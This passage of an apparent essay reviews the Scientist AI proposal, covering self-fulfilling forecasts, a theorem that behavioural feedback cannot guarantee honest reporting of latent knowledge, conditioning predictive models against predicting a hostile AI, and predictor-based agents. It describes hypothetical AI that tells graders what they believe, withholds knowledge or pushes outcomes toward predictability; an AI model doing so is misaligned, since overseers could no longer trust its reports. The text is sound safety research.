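Suppose developers train a predictor in January, publish its forecasts all year, then add the outcomes to the dataset and train a successor. Each training run is consequence-invariant because its dataset is fixed, but the successor learns from data about a world that the first predictor influenced.

This loop is less dangerous than it may look. If each new predictor only predicted whatever had followed the last forecast, the process would be the repeated retraining described earlier, which doesn't favour the more predictable outcome. The Scientist AI should do better, because its records would include the published forecasts as possible causes of later events.

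The incentive comes back if people choose between generations of predictors by their live records. The paper rules this out by barring deployment outcomes from shaping the selection of future predictors. But a company whose forecasts kept failing would surely change its methods. It could obey the rule and still learn from its failures by comparing training recipes only on events that its forecasts had not influenced. Armstrong and O'Rorke's hidden answers would supply some of these events.

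### Eliciting latent knowledge

All these safeguards assume that the predictor reports what its model of the world implies. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a limit on how far training can ensure this. Everitt co-wrote the paper, which uses the same kind of influence diagrams as his other work.

Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same reports, so they can grade answers about temperature. Nobody measures sunshine, so they can't check answers about it against the truth. After training, the AI might report its own best estimate of sunshine, or it might report whatever the people grading it would judge to be true. Both policies would have earned full marks in training if the grading was always correct.

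According to the theorem, no training method that relies on feedback and evaluates only behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues say this also applies to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI.

For ordinary forecasts the problem is limited, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. The guardrail has a harder task. It must compare the probability of harm if the scaffold releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, and the scaffold can only do one of these. Developers can estimate the difference from groups of similar cases, but they can't check it for a single answer.

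The two papers, which share Ward as an author, are compatible because the theorem rules out certainty, while the safety bound guarantees only a low probability. Bengio and colleagues also have a reason to expect the honest policy. The predictor uses the same words for someone's claim and for the fact that would make it true, and it has to fit that fact to measurements, translations and contradictory reports. They argue that a hidden second meaning would explain this evidence less well. The Explainer's reasons are also inputs to the prediction, so people can inspect them.

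They accept that a belief the network can't put into words might escape this check. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) hopes that such a system won't lie, though it may withhold knowledge. That describes the system if training works as intended, but according to the theorem, feedback on behaviour can't guarantee that it will.

### Choosing what an ordinary model predicts

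*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, proposes keeping an ordinary predictive model and choosing carefully what it predicts. To learn about an outbreak, a user could give the model a context in which the next document is a report by a careful epidemiologist. The Scientist AI would instead give the probability that the outbreak will happen.

The main danger they identify is that the model might predict the output of another AI without the user knowing. If the model assigned the highest probability to a hostile AI having written the report, its most accurate prediction would be whatever that AI would write. They propose choosing contexts that make a human author much more likely. The Scientist AI's dataset would record a hostile AI's report only as claims that some source had made.

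Both approaches rely on prediction being a relatively safe training objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because the objective is so simple, training a model to really pursue it should be easier than for any other objective they know of. Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce anything dangerous even when it falls short of the objective. The conditioning approach can start from existing models, which is a practical advantage, but Hubinger and colleagues recommend it only up to roughly human-level abilities.

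Neither approach makes self-fulfilling forecasts go away. A careful epidemiologist whose report will affect the outbreak also has to decide which forecast to publish.

### Agents and cost

LawZero once presented the Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that an honest predictor could also become an agent. A program could ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, then use the answers to choose one. Bengio believes similar mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, but the July paper doesn't cover agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as a subject of current research.

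An agent like this would simplify the world if somebody gave it a goal that is easier to achieve in a more predictable world, such as a good forecasting record. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which discusses an earlier safety result by Bengio and colleagues, observes that no theorem about training can prove that nobody will add a scaffold. The risk is greater if developers then train the predictor on the agent's experience. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor on the results of its own interactions would bring back the pressure they set out to remove.

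This restriction may also make the predictor less capable. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the best way to do science is to seek out information actively, and that correlations alone can't reveal what causes what. If so, a system that can't experiment would always lag behind rivals that can. The paper replies that the scaffold or human researchers can run the searches and experiments and give the results to the predictor. It adds that any trained component that picks these steps should be rewarded only for improving the fit to the posterior. This answers much of the objection, since a predictor can learn about causes from experiments that others have run. But it takes more work than letting the model explore, and experiments on people can influence the events being predicted.

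Money is a more immediate obstacle. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio argues that the design can reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models and need not cost more to train. Critics worry that the system will arrive too late to matter. The paper's predictor does not start from an existing language model, although the paper suggests retraining one on sorted data as a useful test.

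The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a smaller product, a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it will use to train and evaluate core parts of the Scientist AI at scale.

No one seems to have published a test yet of a predictor trained in this way. The paper suggests that developers could help teach the predictor about its own effects by setting up small situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. They could keep some of these situations out of the dataset for testing, using ones that have several self-fulfilling answers, some of which make the outcome more predictable than others. If the predictor's estimates of people's reactions were consistently skewed towards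 the answer that makes the outcome most predictable, training would have failed to make it disinterested.
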